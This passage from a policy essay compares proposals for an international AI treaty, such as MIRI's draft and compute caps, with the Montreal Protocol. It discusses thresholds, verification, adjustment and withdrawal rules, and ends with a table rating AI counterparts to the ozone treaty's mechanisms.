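| 30 days | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 year | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 27 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 years | 81 × 10²⁴ |

Inspections would become harder too. MIRI's draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Training a model with 10²⁴ operations on that many chips takes about two years. After three years of progress at the same rate, training an equally able model on the same chips would take 27 days.

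This is why the draft also restricts research into better training methods. The Montreal Protocol had no such rule and encouraged research on substitutes. Compliance would also be hard to check, because people can develop new training methods without a factory. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, interviews, whistleblowers and inspections of permitted training. They think checking is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

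Even a Montreal adjustment normally takes at least a year from the proposal to the new limit. The AI drafts would allow faster changes. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a conference at least once a year to discuss the thresholds. MIRI's draft has a full review only every three years, but the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

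That veto gives each power more protection than any country had under the Montreal Protocol, and either could use it to block a lower threshold. The old figure would then return, even though models trained within it would become more capable every year. Under the 1987 protocol, by contrast, the 50% cut would go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it. An AI agreement could copy this by lowering its limit each year to a third of the previous level unless both powers voted to keep it unchanged. The United States and China might find this hard to accept, but they would know about it before they signed.

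### Limits that start strict and loosen

The parties to the Montreal Protocol started with a modest cut in ozone-depleting chemicals and tightened it when they learned that substitutes were cheap. Most proposals to limit AI would do the reverse, starting with a strict rule and relaxing it once researchers had made AI safer. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed the ozone treaties and several arms and climate agreements. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty, so the protocol offers little guidance on when to lift a limit.

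*The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on common limits. Developers would not cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. The Turkish news agency Anadolu, in *OpenAI propozon kufizime për superinteligjencën për të ruajtur kontrollin njerëzor*, reports that the limits could change as safeguards improve. Fauchet argues that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them, and expects any standard to need revisiting within a year or two.

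The change of direction also affects what companies would tell regulators. CFC users had reason to hide how easily they could cut their use, whereas AI developers would have reason to exaggerate how safe their models were, because that might raise the limit. Rivals on the ozone technology panel checked one another's claims, but rival AI developers might all want a higher limit and so have little reason to question evidence for it. Finke expects companies to work hard at meeting any condition, whether or not doing so makes AI safer.

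One remedy is to let a council of safety experts decide, but governments may disagree with the council about which dangers count and refuse to join if it can overrule them. Finke recommends restrictions for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. A longer wait could let an outsider catch up before a member was free to respond. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the other members could make sure that the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

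Starting with a weak limit would be easier politically, but it carries a risk that the ozone parties did not face. Ozone damage built up slowly, so they could tighten a limit that was too weak. Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on AI must come before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would also have to control its use. They suggest starting with milder steps, such as emergency contacts, advance notice of large training runs and joint tests of inspection methods. These steps would prepare for a limit, as the Vienna Convention did for the Montreal Protocol.

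### Is ozone the right comparison?

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the world's move from CFCs to safer HFCs under the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. It proposes that a single international institution develop the most advanced AI while member states ban everyone else from doing so. The Montreal Protocol never put one institution in charge of making refrigerants, so the precedent supports only part of the plan.

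The comparison may not hold at all, because *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. CFCs had little military value and companies could replace them, so their phase-out is not a counterexample. The paper instead considers an international monopoly, which would need less intrusive monitoring but might require states to give up some sovereignty.

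The international ban on using or transferring lasers designed to blind people, which Scher and colleagues cite, partly answers this objection. It shows that governments can act early against a new weapon, but such lasers would hardly have decided a war. Most of the other precedents in MIRI's draft come from arms control, where the great powers have limited weapons without giving up all of them. An agreement on civilian AI alone would avoid part of the objection but leave military projects free to continue.

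The objection is strongest against using trade bans or payments to persuade the United States and China, because neither is likely to trade a decisive military advantage for access to chips. It matters less for the many countries that have no prospect of such an advantage. For them, the Montreal tools compare with their AI counterparts like this:

| Montreal mechanism | AI counterpart | Rating | Reason |
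|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on trade in the chemicals with non-parties | Refusing chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders | Close | A few companies control the supply, but their home governments and China would all have to take part |
| Ban on products containing the chemicals | Blocking trade in models and AI services | Partial | Governments can stop companies that sell openly, but people can copy or distil models |
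| Proposed ban on products made with the chemicals | Blocking goods and services made with AI | Missing | The product rarely shows that anyone used AI, and the parties rejected the CFC version for a similar reason |
| Payment of agreed incremental costs | Paying countries to give up a capability | Missing | Nobody can check the value of a model that a country did not build |
| Transfer of substitute technology | Supervised access to computing power and finished models | Partial | It can reward members, but it may spread dangerous skills or leave them dependent |
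| Expert panels | The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel | Partial | They assess the evidence regularly, but no international limit depends on their findings |
| Binding adjustments | The EU's power to change its threshold, and similar powers in draft treaties | Partial | The EU's power works only in its own market, and an AI limit would need changing much more often |
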